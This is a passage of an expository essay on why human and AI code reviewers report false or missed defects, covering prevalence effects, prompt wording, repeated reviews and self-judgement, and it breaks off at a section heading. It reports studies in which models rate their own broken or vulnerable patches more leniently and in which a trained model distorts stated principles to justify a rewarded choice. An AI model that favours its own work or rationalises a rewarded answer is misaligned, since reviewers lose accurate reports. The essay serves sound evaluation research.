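After several reviews of a codebase, the obvious defects are gone and a reviewer mostly sees sound code. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied what happens to people's standards when what they are looking for becomes scarce. In the first of seven studies, 21 students judged 1,000 dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout, while for the others that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the 200th dot. The second group began to call dots in the ambiguous middle of the range blue after earlier calling them not blue.

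The effect still appeared when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. Asking students to be consistent did not stop it, nor did adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent. Compared with students given neither the instruction nor the bonus, the shift on the study's statistical measure was about 30% smaller for students given both, but about 27% larger for those given the instruction alone. The last two studies used more complex categories. Students who saw fewer threatening faces began to call more neutral faces threatening, and students who saw fewer unethical research proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

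Rare defects do not always make reviewers report more false ones, and some research has found the opposite. In a simulated baggage check by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed a far larger share of guns and knives when these appeared in 2% of bags than when they appeared in half. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues, 2021) traced much of the disagreement to feedback. Its 51 participants judged coloured dots as the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. When they learned after each dot whether they had been right, they became stricter about what counted as blue. Without that feedback, they became looser. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from rounded to bumpy, gave similar results, except that people who had done the feedback trials first did not loosen their standard afterwards.

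Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "yes" less often and compensate by loosening their threshold, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and tighten it. In both conditions, the threshold moved but the ability to tell blue from purple stayed about the same. A looser threshold means fewer missed defects but more false reports. Many code reviewers get little prompt feedback, especially about the defects they missed, so the looser threshold may be the more relevant case. However, nobody in these studies reviewed code, and "blue" has no correct boundary, while the question of whether an overflow can happen has a correct answer. Severity is a closer parallel, because a reviewer who has run out of serious flaws might start to report minor ones as serious.

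Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. Lyu and colleagues reproduced it with new participants in their no-feedback condition. FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change* proposes the study for replication. A researcher's comment there from March 2026 reports that Levari's original data yield the published result for the first study, but that a student's attempt with new online participants failed. Clearer Thinking repeated a related experiment, in which women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to judge ambiguous ones overweight. The replication had 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original, and found a far smaller effect in the same direction that was not statistically significant. The replicators attribute this mainly to the design, which showed very few bodies in the range where judgements were most likely to shift.

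### Reviewers, testers and forensic examiners

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 reviewers a short manuscript about whether rewarding children for an activity undermines their interest in it. All the reviewers came from the list of guest reviewers for a journal that championed behaviourist psychology, whose supporters mostly denied this effect. Every copy had the same introduction and methods. The results favoured the behaviourist view in some copies, contradicted it in others, and were ambiguous or missing in the rest.

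Sixty-seven reviews came back. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the same methods an average of 4.2 when the results were welcome and 2.4 when they were not. The manuscript also contained an unintended error, a claim that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three. 25% of the reviewers with welcome results pointed it out, compared with 71% of those with unwelcome results.

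The error was real, so the harsher reviewers were more accurate on this point. Reviewers who liked the results produced false negatives. The same leniency toward a defect report would produce false positives. Mahoney did not count invented criticisms, so the experiment cannot show how many false positives hostility adds. However, identical methods were rated both 4.2 and 2.4, so at least one of those ratings was wrong.

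Mahoney suggested that journals might ask reviewers to assess a study's relevance and methods before seeing its results. Reviewers whose copies had no results had no outcome to agree or disagree with, and 36% of them noticed the error, much closer to the 25% than to the 71%. This rate may be low partly because only the copies with results contained a second clue, a table with data for 12 children. The groups were also small, with about a dozen reviewers each, and the two versions with ambiguous results gave 54% and 29%. Still, the pattern fits the account by Trouche and colleagues, in which disagreement prompts careful reading. A judge with no stake in a claim may be less thorough than one who expects it to be wrong.

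Mahoney called the effect confirmatory bias, but the experiment can't separate belief from desire, because behaviourists both expected rewards to be harmless and had reasons to want that result. A later experiment by Emerson and colleagues, summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), used reviewers with no obvious allegiance. In it, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed one of two versions of a clinical trial, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, scored its methods lower and were less likely to recommend it. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results* describes a more recent field experiment, preregistered (its plan was on record beforehand), that found a preference for positive results, but not a large one. According to Discover, earlier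 studies with similar designs had generally found larger effects.

Mahoney's reviewers also disagreed with one another. Their agreement about the methods was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although they had predicted 0.69. Independence between judges was valuable in the previous section because each judge was also accurate. Combining judges whose verdicts are mostly noise helps very little, even though they are independent too.

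Software testers resemble the participants in Wason's task. In experiments published in 1994, Barbee Teasley, Laura Leventhal and colleagues found that testers favoured inputs that the specification told the program to handle over inputs outside it. The testers assumed that the program worked, so their positive tests tended to leave defects hidden. A reviewer who starts by assuming that the program has a bug can use the same strategy and report a defect that doesn't exist. The testers' bias toward confirming that software works is therefore not evidence that they, or models, will report false defects.

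Information about a case can change a forensic examiner's judgment of the same evidence. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the same examiners had declared a match about five years earlier. The researchers told them the prints came from the case in which the FBI wrongly matched a man to the Madrid train bombings. Only one examiner repeated the original verdict, while three said the prints did not match and one could not decide. Five examiners are too few to estimate a rate, but the study compared each examiner's verdicts on the same prints.

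Dror and others later proposed a fixed order for examining evidence, called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first records what the crime-scene print shows, then sees the suspect's print, and gets other information about the case only when needed. A judge of a defect report would first write down what the function does and which checks protect it, and only then read the report. The judge would still have a specific claim to check, which full blinding would remove. Like giving the judge a fresh context, this procedure does not help if the code itself is misleading.

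### Where the comparison with models holds

The table sets out which of these effects depend on wanting something and what might produce similar behaviour in a model.

| Effect in people | Does it need a wish? | Possible counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests that would come out "yes" either way | No | Rereading the suspicious line instead of looking for a guard |
| Going easy on arguments one agrees with | No | Judging a finding with the argument for it still in the session |
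| Being swayed by case information | No | A prompt or earlier message that implies the right verdict |
| Widening a category as cases become rare | No | Unclear; one small network leaned the other way |
| Stopping once the preferred answer looks justified | In Ditto and Lopez's account, yes | A limit on steps, or training that rewards reports |
| Protecting a theory, an income or a reputation | Yes | Only training that rewards similar behaviour |

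The comparison between people and models is strongest for the choice of tests. Klayman and Ha's equation describes any procedure that picks out cases and then checks them, whether a person or a model carries it out. If a model confirms an overflow by rereading the line that copies the data, the check is uninformative for the same reason it would be if a person did it.

An earlier argument can influence people and models in similar ways, but the mechanism may differ. A person remembers arguing for a conclusion and may feel committed to it. A language model computes its next words from the text in its context, so an earlier argument can affect its verdict simply as input. Deleting the argument from the context removes its influence completely, which is impossible with a person's memory, though the code itself can still mislead the model. In the medical-image experiment described earlier, models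 were more lenient toward their own errors even with fresh contexts and unlabelled answers, but people in the disguised-argument experiment rejected most of their own bad arguments. This contrast may not reflect a difference between people and models, because the people also believed that they had given a different answer, and nothing similar had influenced the models.

The analogy with people is weakest when targets are rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a version of the blue-dot task, then tested it with one category made scarce. The network favoured the common category. It caught only 61% of the rare cases, but 99% of the cases it labelled as rare were correct. A code reviewer with those rates would miss many defects and make very few false reports. The paper notes that systems trained to minimise errors generally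 behave this way unless something in the training corrects for it. The network learned from labelled examples, so it is more like the people who received feedback, who also became stricter. It also had only one hidden unit, so its behaviour is weak evidence about large language models. If a reviewing model reports too much when defects are rare, the cause may be unrelated to the human effect, such as a request that implies there are defects to find.

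Desire is harder to apply to models as an explanation, since nobody needs to assume that a model wants its findings to be true. But training can produce the same behaviour even if the model has no such desire. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely if they earned a high score. If the score gives a point for every planted defect the model reports and subtracts nothing for false reports, the best strategy is to report every suspicious place. A model trained this way would behave like the bounty hunter, even on a task where no points are at stake. People may respond to rewards similarly, since Klayman and Ha cite experiments suggesting that participants concentrate more on getting a yes from each test when they are rewarded for each success instead of only for finding the rule.

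Kunda's limit might also be looser for models. People who want a conclusion are held back when they cannot construct a plausible case for it, but a model can easily write a fluent justification for many false findings. This is speculation, and it depends on how well the model, or whoever reads its report, can tell a plausible case from a correct one.

Experiments could separate some of these explanations. Researchers can test whether the argument affects the verdict by removing only the finder's reasoning and leaving the code and the finding unchanged. They can test the effect of rewards by training otherwise identical models with and without a penalty for false reports. Human motives respond to what is at stake at the time, as when Ditto and Lopez's participants searched longer on behalf of a student they liked. Researchers could test for a similar response in a model by changing who benefits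 from a finding while keeping the evidence the same. If the model's verdicts changed, they would resemble motivated reasoning in one more respect, though the model might only be imitating how people write when they have something to gain.

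## Experiments on how the request changes what a model reports

A request to find defects implies that there are some, which alone may make a model report more. Researchers test this by giving a model the same code with different instructions. The extra findings can be false or can be real defects that the model would otherwise have left out, so the test needs both sound and defective code.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

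Jin and Chen used more than 700 short Python tasks from three benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP contain small programming exercises, and QuixBugs contains 40 classic algorithms. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. Five models, none newer than 2025, judged whether each program met its requirement. With the first prompt they answered only yes or no, and with the second they also gave a reason. With the third, a model that answered "no" had to explain the problem and then fix the code. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of correct programs that the model rejected, and the second is the percentage of buggy programs that it accepted.

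| Model | HumanEval: verdict | HumanEval: verdict, reason | HumanEval: verdict, reason, fix | MBPP: verdict | MBPP: verdict, reason | MBPP: verdict, reason, fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 / 2 | 59 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 36 / 4 | 74 / 0 | 88 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 / 9 | 23 / 7 | 34 / 5 | 35 / 10 | 35 / 11 | 40 / 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 / 2 | 34 / 1 | 36 / 1 | 59 / 7 | 56 / 7 | 62 / 5 |
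| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 / 17 | 87 / 7 | 84 / 6 | 75 / 4 | 92 / 0 | 88 / 2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36 / 7 | 31 / 15 | 49 / 5 | 61 / 5 | 48 / 7 | 74 / 4 |

All five models rejected more correct programs when they had to supply a fix than when they gave only a verdict, and the same was true on QuixBugs. Asking for a reason but no fix had no consistent effect. It more than doubled GPT-4o's rejections of correct HumanEval programs but reduced Mistral's rejections on every benchmark.

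The stricter verdicts caught some extra bugs but also rejected many more correct programs. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs with the verdict-only prompt and almost none with the full prompt, but its rejections of correct programs rose from 184 to 451. That is about 14 more false positives for each extra bug caught, in a set where half the programs are buggy. If only 1% of programs were buggy, the same error rates would produce about 1,400 more false positives for each extra bug caught.

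All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model that followed them answered before writing any explanation or fix. The instruction alone must therefore have changed the verdict. GPT-4o and Llama became much stricter even with the second prompt, which asked for a reason whether the answer was "yes" or "no". The full prompt asked for further work only after a "no", which might suggest that "no" is the expected answer, but that cannot explain the stricter verdicts with the second prompt. In 61 cases, GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, and in 93% of those it rejected a program while giving reasons to accept it.

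When Jin and Chen used the full prompt again as the baseline for another test, Gemini rejected 25% of the correct HumanEval programs, down from 34% the first time and no more than with the verdict-only prompt. Its rejections on the other two benchmarks were also below the verdict-only level. Claude's HumanEval figure rose from 36% to 46%. Variation of this size could explain the whole effect for Gemini, but not for GPT-4o.

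Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell sound code from defective code and the threshold at which the reviewer reports a defect. The usual measure of ability, d′, is calculated from the two error rates and is 0 at chance. On HumanEval, changing from the verdict-only prompt to the full prompt leaves Gemini's d′ at 2.0 and lowers Mistral's from 1.9 to 1.7 and Llama's from 0.8 to 0.5. Claude's rises from 2.6 to 2.9, but only because it accepted one buggy program instead of four. The request for a fix therefore mostly lowered the threshold and did little to improve ability.

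In the example of 10,000 functions, the reviewer finds 90 of 100 defects and makes 495 false findings, so its precision is 15%. If a request that encouraged more reports lowered the reviewer's threshold until it found 95 defects, the standard model with normal curves of equal width predicts 990 false findings and a precision of 9%. With a stricter request that reduced the defects found to 80, the model predicts about 184 false findings and a precision of 30%. Wording can therefore reduce false reports substantially without making the reviewer better at telling defects from correct code, provided that missing more defects is acceptable.

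### What the wrong explanations had in common

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Almost half (48%) made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. Another 14% added a requirement that was not in the description, 13% alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal", and 12% misread the description. Few complained about style or speed.

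Many of these claims would be hard to make if the model had to quote the requirement that the code violates and give an input and the wrong output it produces. Jin and Chen recommend demanding both. If a model still made such a claim, a judge could check it by running the code on that input.

Models often misdiagnosed the bug even when they were right to reject the program. When models given the full prompt rejected buggy programs, their explanations identified the right type of bug between 38% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. They described the symptom correctly more than 90% of the time, but for most bugs the symptom is just that the program gives the wrong output.

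Some rejections of "correct" code may also have been justified. *Pramana* (2026) reports that the same models with the same prompt had a false positive rate about 40 percentage points higher on MBPP than on HumanEval. Case-by-case checks showed that some of the extra rejections were for real defects that MBPP's tests miss. The samples were small, with 60 correct programs from MBPP and 40 from HumanEval, and the prompt may have suited HumanEval better. Still, the HumanEval columns in the table are a more reliable guide to false positives than the MBPP columns.

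### Describing the code before judging it

An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tried two prompts without the fix step. With one, models had to list everything the program is required to do and check the code against each item. With the other, they had to summarise the requirement, describe what the code does and compare the two.

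On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 48% of correct programs with a verdict-only prompt and 89% when it also had to explain and fix. It rejected 28% with the list of obligations and 15% with the comparison. Gemini rejected 41% with the verdict-only prompt, 32% with the list and 26% with the comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed little, rejecting 22%, 17% and 22% with the same three prompts. Across three models and three benchmarks, the list and the comparison each led to fewer rejections of correct programs than the verdict-only prompt in seven of nine cases. The worst exception was GPT-4o on MBPP, where the list of obligations raised rejections from 36% to 52%.

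Dropping the fix step cannot explain the improvement over the verdict-only prompt, which had no fix step either. The models more likely improved because they wrote down what the code does before they judged it. Forensic examiners work in a similar order under linear sequential unmasking.

However, the 2025 study used only correct programs, so a model that approved everything would have had a perfect score. The new prompts may therefore have made models more lenient without making them more accurate. With a verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 48% of correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study but 26% in the later 2026 study, so rates can be safely compared only within one experiment.

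### Using the fix as a test

The request for a fix made most models stricter, but the fix itself is useful evidence. In the 2026 study, whenever a model rejected a program and supplied a corrected version, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written from the requirement. The result decided what happened to the rejection:

- If both versions passed and gave the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the filter overturned the rejection.
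- If the original passed and the fix failed, the model had broken working code, and the filter again overturned the rejection.
- If the original failed and the fix passed, the rejection stood.
- If both failed, the filter used the benchmark's tests alone, and the model could judge again up to twice with the failed tests in view.

With the filter, the share of correct programs that the five models rejected fell on average from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP. The share of buggy programs they accepted on HumanEval rose slightly, from 3.7% to 4.6%. The filter therefore kept about 99% of the true findings on HumanEval and 30% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.3. A filter with that ratio would raise precision in the running example from 15% to 38%.

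These figures overstate how well the method works, because the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests, which correct programs pass. Running those tests without any model would have cleared nearly all of the correct programs, and a project with tests that good would have little need for the model's verdict. Comparing the original and repaired programs on new inputs could still work elsewhere. If a proposed repair changes no output on any input that the requirement allows, the finding is probably false, and this check doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. For a large program, though, someone must first find inputs that reach the code in question.

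### Looking for violations or checking compliance

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether asking for defects leads models to report them. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, they gave eight models 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and the 435 repaired versions, and changed only the words around the code. In one comparison, they asked the models either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of those guidelines.

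Asking models to find violations, rather than to verify compliance, raised the share of vulnerable code they flagged by an average of 20 percentage points and the share of repaired code by 18. The increases were 17 and 23 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 11 and 14 for GPT-5.2, so both models' false positive rates rose more than their detection rates. Most of the average increase in detection came from the request to find violations, which raised detection by 16 points over a neutral request. The request to verify compliance lowered it by less than 4.

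A statement about consequences had an even larger effect, but only in one direction. When all eight models were told that failing to identify vulnerable code could lead to a security breach, they detected about as much vulnerable code, on average, as with the neutral request. When they were told instead that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and avoids delays from false alarms, their detection fell by 25 points. A developer who adds a line about avoiding false alarms may also lose many real findings.

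Changing the stated author of the code had less predictable effects. When the code was attributed to a junior developer instead of a principal security engineer, the five open-weight models flagged more of it, both vulnerable and repaired. GPT-5.2 flagged slightly less, and Claude flagged about the same amount overall because its verdicts shifted in both directions.

Across all 48 combinations of model and wording, a one-point rise in the detection of vulnerable code came with a 0.99-point rise in false positives. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob that makes a model more or less likely to report a vulnerability without making it better at recognising one. This agrees with the d′ values calculated above, but the models' poor performance weakens the evidence. Precision stayed between 49% and 55% in a set where half the code was vulnerable, so the models could barely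 distinguish vulnerable code from its repaired version. If a model cannot tell two groups apart, anything that makes it flag more of one will make it flag more of the other. Changing the wording might improve accuracy more in a model that can tell them apart.

Some of the extra detections were also correct only by luck. GPT-5.2 called nine vulnerable samples safe under the neutral request but vulnerable when the supposed author was a principal engineer. Two of its nine explanations identified the actual flaw, two were partly right and five were clearly wrong. In one sample, duplicate names in an input file could crash the program. GPT-5.2 first called the code safe, then reported a dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid) that did not exist. The benchmark counts that as a success, but a maintainer would receive a false report. The ten-word limit on explanations may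 have made some of them look worse than they were.

### Sending the reviewer back for more

Another way to ask for more defects is to repeat the review. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted 150 defects, five in each of ten code artifacts, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. In one design, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each artifact once in a fresh context. In three others, a second session then reviewed the same artifact, either alone, with questions from the first reviewer, or with those questions and answers from a session that played the author. The table gives totals per artifact after all rounds. A duplicate is a finding about a planted defect that another finding had already identified.

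| Design | All findings | Planted defects found | False findings | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 |
| Second review with questions | 15.4 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 |
| Independent second review | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 |

With questions and answers, the second round found 0.37 new planted defects per artifact and added 3.24 false findings, about nine for each real one. Song attributes this to "false positive pressure", meaning that the first round finds the easy defects and the second reviewer, still expected to report something, reports defects that don't exist.

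The independent second review does not fit that explanation well. People may widen a category when cases become rare, but this reviewer had no sign that defects had become rare, because it had no information about the first round and nobody had repaired the defects. It added 4.47 false findings, fewer than the 5.23 from a single review. The total number of findings, 18.4, is almost exactly twice the 9.3 from one review, as would happen if the model did the same job twice and someone combined the two lists.

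Reviewers who did see the earlier questions added even fewer false findings: 3.94 when they saw only the questions and 3.24 when they also saw the answers. If pressure to find something new were the main cause, these reviewers should have added the most. Pressure could still play some part, because they might have reported even less if the instructions had made clear that an empty list was acceptable. An experimenter could test this by repairing the defects from the first round, or using artifacts with no defects, and comparing reviewers who must find something new with reviewers who may report nothing.

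The scoring makes the second round look worse than it was because Song counts duplicates against precision, which falls from 30% for one review to 20% with questions and answers. If duplicates are merged first, the totals give a fall from 34% to 26%. If each duplicate counts as a true finding, since it describes a real defect, precision is 44% in both cases and 47% with the independent second review. The longer list therefore contains about the same proportion of true statements, but many of them repeat each other.

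Some of the "false" findings may also be real, because any finding that did not match a planted defect counted as false, even if it described a genuine defect already in the artifact. In one example, the second round produced seven new findings about a piece of code, and only one matched a planted defect. The other six included speculative performance concerns, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases. A maintainer might not want these, but they are closer to overstated reports than to invented ones.

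A pilot provided a small test of wording. At first, the second reviewer also had to check whether the author's answers were correct, and in one case three of its four new findings were about the answers rather than the artifact. Song then told reviewers to use the answers only for reference and to look for new errors in the artifact, but false findings fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

If repeated reviews mostly add findings, it is better to keep only the findings they share. Song ran three separate reviews and kept findings that appeared in at least two. This scored 0.393 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 0.376 for one review and 0.303 for the round of questions and answers. The gain over one review is small, so either the reviews repeated many of the same false findings, or many real ones appeared in only one review.

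### Eager requests on real pull requests

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on real code changes, which accumulation does not explain. The study used 174 pull requests (proposed changes to a project), each of which had introduced a bug that someone later fixed. One agent reviewed each change in a single pass. A second agent started the same way, then received instructions to find missed bugs and improve its comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each comment as a match for the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise (wrong, irrelevant or insignificant).

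Searching for missed bugs raised GPT-5.2's recall from 27% to 33%, but it also raised the share of comments that were noise from 16% to 34%. With the smaller GPT-5 mini, recall rose from 18% to 28% and noise from 26% to 52%. The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 found about 10 more of the known bugs and made about 160 more noisy comments, although its total number of comments fell from roughly 1,320 to 1,120. Because the total fell, the search can't have simply added new comments to the original list. The agent apparently replaced harmless suggestions with doubtful claims when told to find missed bugs, which is closer to what Song describes. But a single model decided what counted as noise, and the second agent differed from the first in its number of passes as well as its instructions.

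A cautious request can also lead a model to report fewer real bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested newer agents on 1,000 changes from public projects, each with one human-verified bug. The standard prompt encouraged agents to report only important findings. A prompt asking for a comprehensive list, ranked by severity, improved detection of the known bugs by up to 5.8% at a 10% higher cost. The main score counted only the first five findings, so agents could not improve it just by making their lists longer. The benchmark doesn't measure how many of the other findings were false.

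Models also differ in how much they report when the request stays the same. For bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, Claude Opus 4.6 made about two findings per review and Claude Opus 5 made about six. The first finding matched the known bug 45% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 48% for Opus 5. At least one of the first five findings matched it 59% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 80% for Opus 5. Much of the newer model's advantage therefore came from the later findings in its longer list. A prompt that works well with one model may produce too many or too few findings with the next.

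### From finding defects to judging one's own findings

None of these experiments had a model judge its own findings. Jin and Chen's models judged benchmark programs, and Song's second reviewers looked at the artifact again without deciding whether the first reviewer's findings were true. Strictness also removes false positives when a model judges findings, whereas it creates them when a model judges programs.

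The closest evidence comes from another part of Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, in which models were told that an automated security analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. A model that judges its own finding has a similar label in its context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 32 percentage points more of the repaired code when the label was VULNERABLE than when it was SAFE. GPT-5.2 flagged 11 points less in the same comparison. Mistral Small 3 also went against an explicit label, but it followed a milder statement that the code had passed or failed checks. The same statement about an earlier finding can therefore lead one model to approve the finding and another to reject it.

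These labels came from an unnamed tool and had no argument attached, whereas a finder that checks its own work can read its whole case for the defect, so the results may differ. An experiment closer to self-judging would take a fixed set of a model's own findings, some true and some false, and ask the model to confirm them in one condition and refute them in the other. If the request only moves the threshold, as it mostly did for code, asking for a refutation would remove real defects along with false ones, and the experimenter would have to compare the approval rates for both to see whether the judge had improved.

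## Experiments on models judging their own work

In most experiments on self-judgement, a model assesses code or answers it produced, not defects it reported. Leniency in these experiments therefore suggests that the model misses defects, but does not directly show that it reports false ones. The experiments are still useful because researchers can keep the work the same and change the conversation around it to find out what makes a model lenient.

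### One patch in three positions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in public software projects, and then rate each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. They picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common, and ran the benchmark's tests to see which patches worked. The models rated patches in three arrangements:

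- In a new context, the user pasted the patch into a fresh conversation and asked for a rating.
- In the previous-turn arrangement, the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own last reply, and the user's next message asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn arrangement, a single request asked the model to write a patch and rate it in one reply.

Khullar and colleagues use the term "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct, or less risky, when the conversation implies that the model itself took it. Each of the ten models they tested showed the bias on at least one task, but not on every task.

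They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the values for patches that GPT-5 wrote and rated. The last two columns are converted from these values, assuming that the ratings of working and broken patches follow normal curves of equal width.

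| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Broken patches accepted if 95% of working ones are | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 | 5% | 19 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 37% | 2.6 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 46% | 2.0 |

A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 is enough to turn an excellent judge into a weak one. If a judge had these acceptance rates for the 585 findings of the running example, precision would rise from 15% to 78% if it judged in a new context, but only to 27% if it judged in the same turn.

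AUROC fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. If GPT-5 had raised its ratings equally for every patch it recognised as its own, AUROC would not have changed, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. The effect is therefore worse than that of most of the wording changes described earlier, which mainly moved the threshold.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99, even in the two arrangements that presented the patches as Claude's own. That comparison changes both the judge and the author, but Khullar and colleagues also had models rate one another's patches, and ratings rose most when a model judged its own. A developer who tests a self-checking prompt on stored patches from another model could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 in testing and get 0.89 in use.

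The patches may have been unusually easy to judge. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a d′ of about 3.3, higher than any value calculated in the previous section for much shorter programs. The conversations were also short, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Stating the author and thinking for longer

Telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect on how risky it rated the patch. Khullar and colleagues lured models into writing patches with a vulnerability, then had the models rate the patches for security risk, not correctness, on a ten-point scale. In a new context, they told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other across these three conditions. The same models gave much lower risk ratings when the patch appeared in the conversation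 as their own reply.

Nobody has established why this bias occurs. The results suggest that it requires both a text like those the model itself writes and a conversation that presents the text as something the model did earlier. Telling the model "you wrote this" meets neither condition. Khullar and colleagues suspect that training a model to act as a coherent agent also makes it stand by what it has already done, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

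Their comparison also can't detect some kinds of leniency, because it only measures how far ratings rise above those given in a new context. If the model misreads a line when writing the patch and again in a new context, the mistake affects both ratings. The small models that judged medical images, described earlier, favoured their own errors even in new contexts with no label. GPT-5 scored 0.99 in a new context, so it can have repeated few misreadings on these patches, but harder code might produce more.

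Khullar and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4 different budgets for hidden reasoning, again with security ratings, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Longer reasoning starts from the same conversation, so the model can use it to elaborate the view it already holds. They recommend reducing the bias by moving the work into a new context, which takes more compute because the model has to process the text again.

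### Holding on to a visible answer

When a developer asks a model "Are you sure?", the model can still see its first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of seeing that answer in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They gave Gemma 3 12B a set of 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt asked for a final answer and either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". Some of these prompts also included advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose what it recommended.

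Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. With no advice, it never changed its answer when it could see the first one, and the published averages imply that it changed about 12% of its answers when it could not.

Keeping an answer when there is no new information isn't a mistake in itself. The model's confidence is more telling. Kumaran and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities the model gave to the two options. Without advice, the model's confidence almost exactly matched that of an ideal reasoner when its answer was hidden, but was 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible, although the model had received no new information.

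Simple copying does not explain this. In another test, the model had to pick the even one of two numbers, and the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the researchers left its own answer in place. It was rereading the question and could reject a plainly wrong answer. But a model's false finding in a large program is rarely so plainly wrong.

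Opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have when the model's first answer was hidden, and about twice as much when the answer was visible. With the answer hidden, the model changed its answer 85% of the time after opposing advice. Supporting advice had about the right effect on its confidence.

Asking "Are you sure?" can therefore fail in two ways. If the model takes it as a neutral question, it may keep a false finding because it can still see the finding. If the model takes it as an objection, it may withdraw the finding too easily, whether or not the defect is real. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them. All these models are old, and the tasks were quiz questions and simple arithmetic, so the percentages may not apply to code review by current agents.

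### Justifications learned in training

Training, like the conversation, can push a model toward one verdict. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct by reinforcement learning and then gave it instructions that conflicted with what the training had rewarded. In one setting, they rewarded the model for recommending a small payoff now over a larger one later, then gave it a list of principles that favoured waiting.

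Over ten rounds of training, the model followed the principles less and less. In its written reasoning, it increasingly distorted them to justify the rewarded choice. The same thing happened when Howe and Carroll rewarded the opposite choice and reversed the principles, so the model's arguments depended on which choice was rewarded, not on the merits of either option. The pattern appeared in all five settings, which included choosing between safe and risky bets and responding to harmful requests.

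Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also scored 50 of the examples and was within one point of Gemini on 46. In most settings, the prompt asked the model being scored to state the answer it thought was right before working through the principles, which encourages after-the-fact justification. When the researchers instead told it to follow the principles directly, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less steadily.

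Howe and Carroll take the term "motivated reasoning" from psychology, but they measure it from the arguments a model writes, without assuming that the model wants anything. A model rewarded in training for reporting defects and then told to reject every unproven finding would face a similar conflict between training and instructions. If it responded in the same way, a fresh session would not remove the tendency, because it would come from training. This extends a result from a small model to a different task and has not been tested.

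### A result that shrank after an audit

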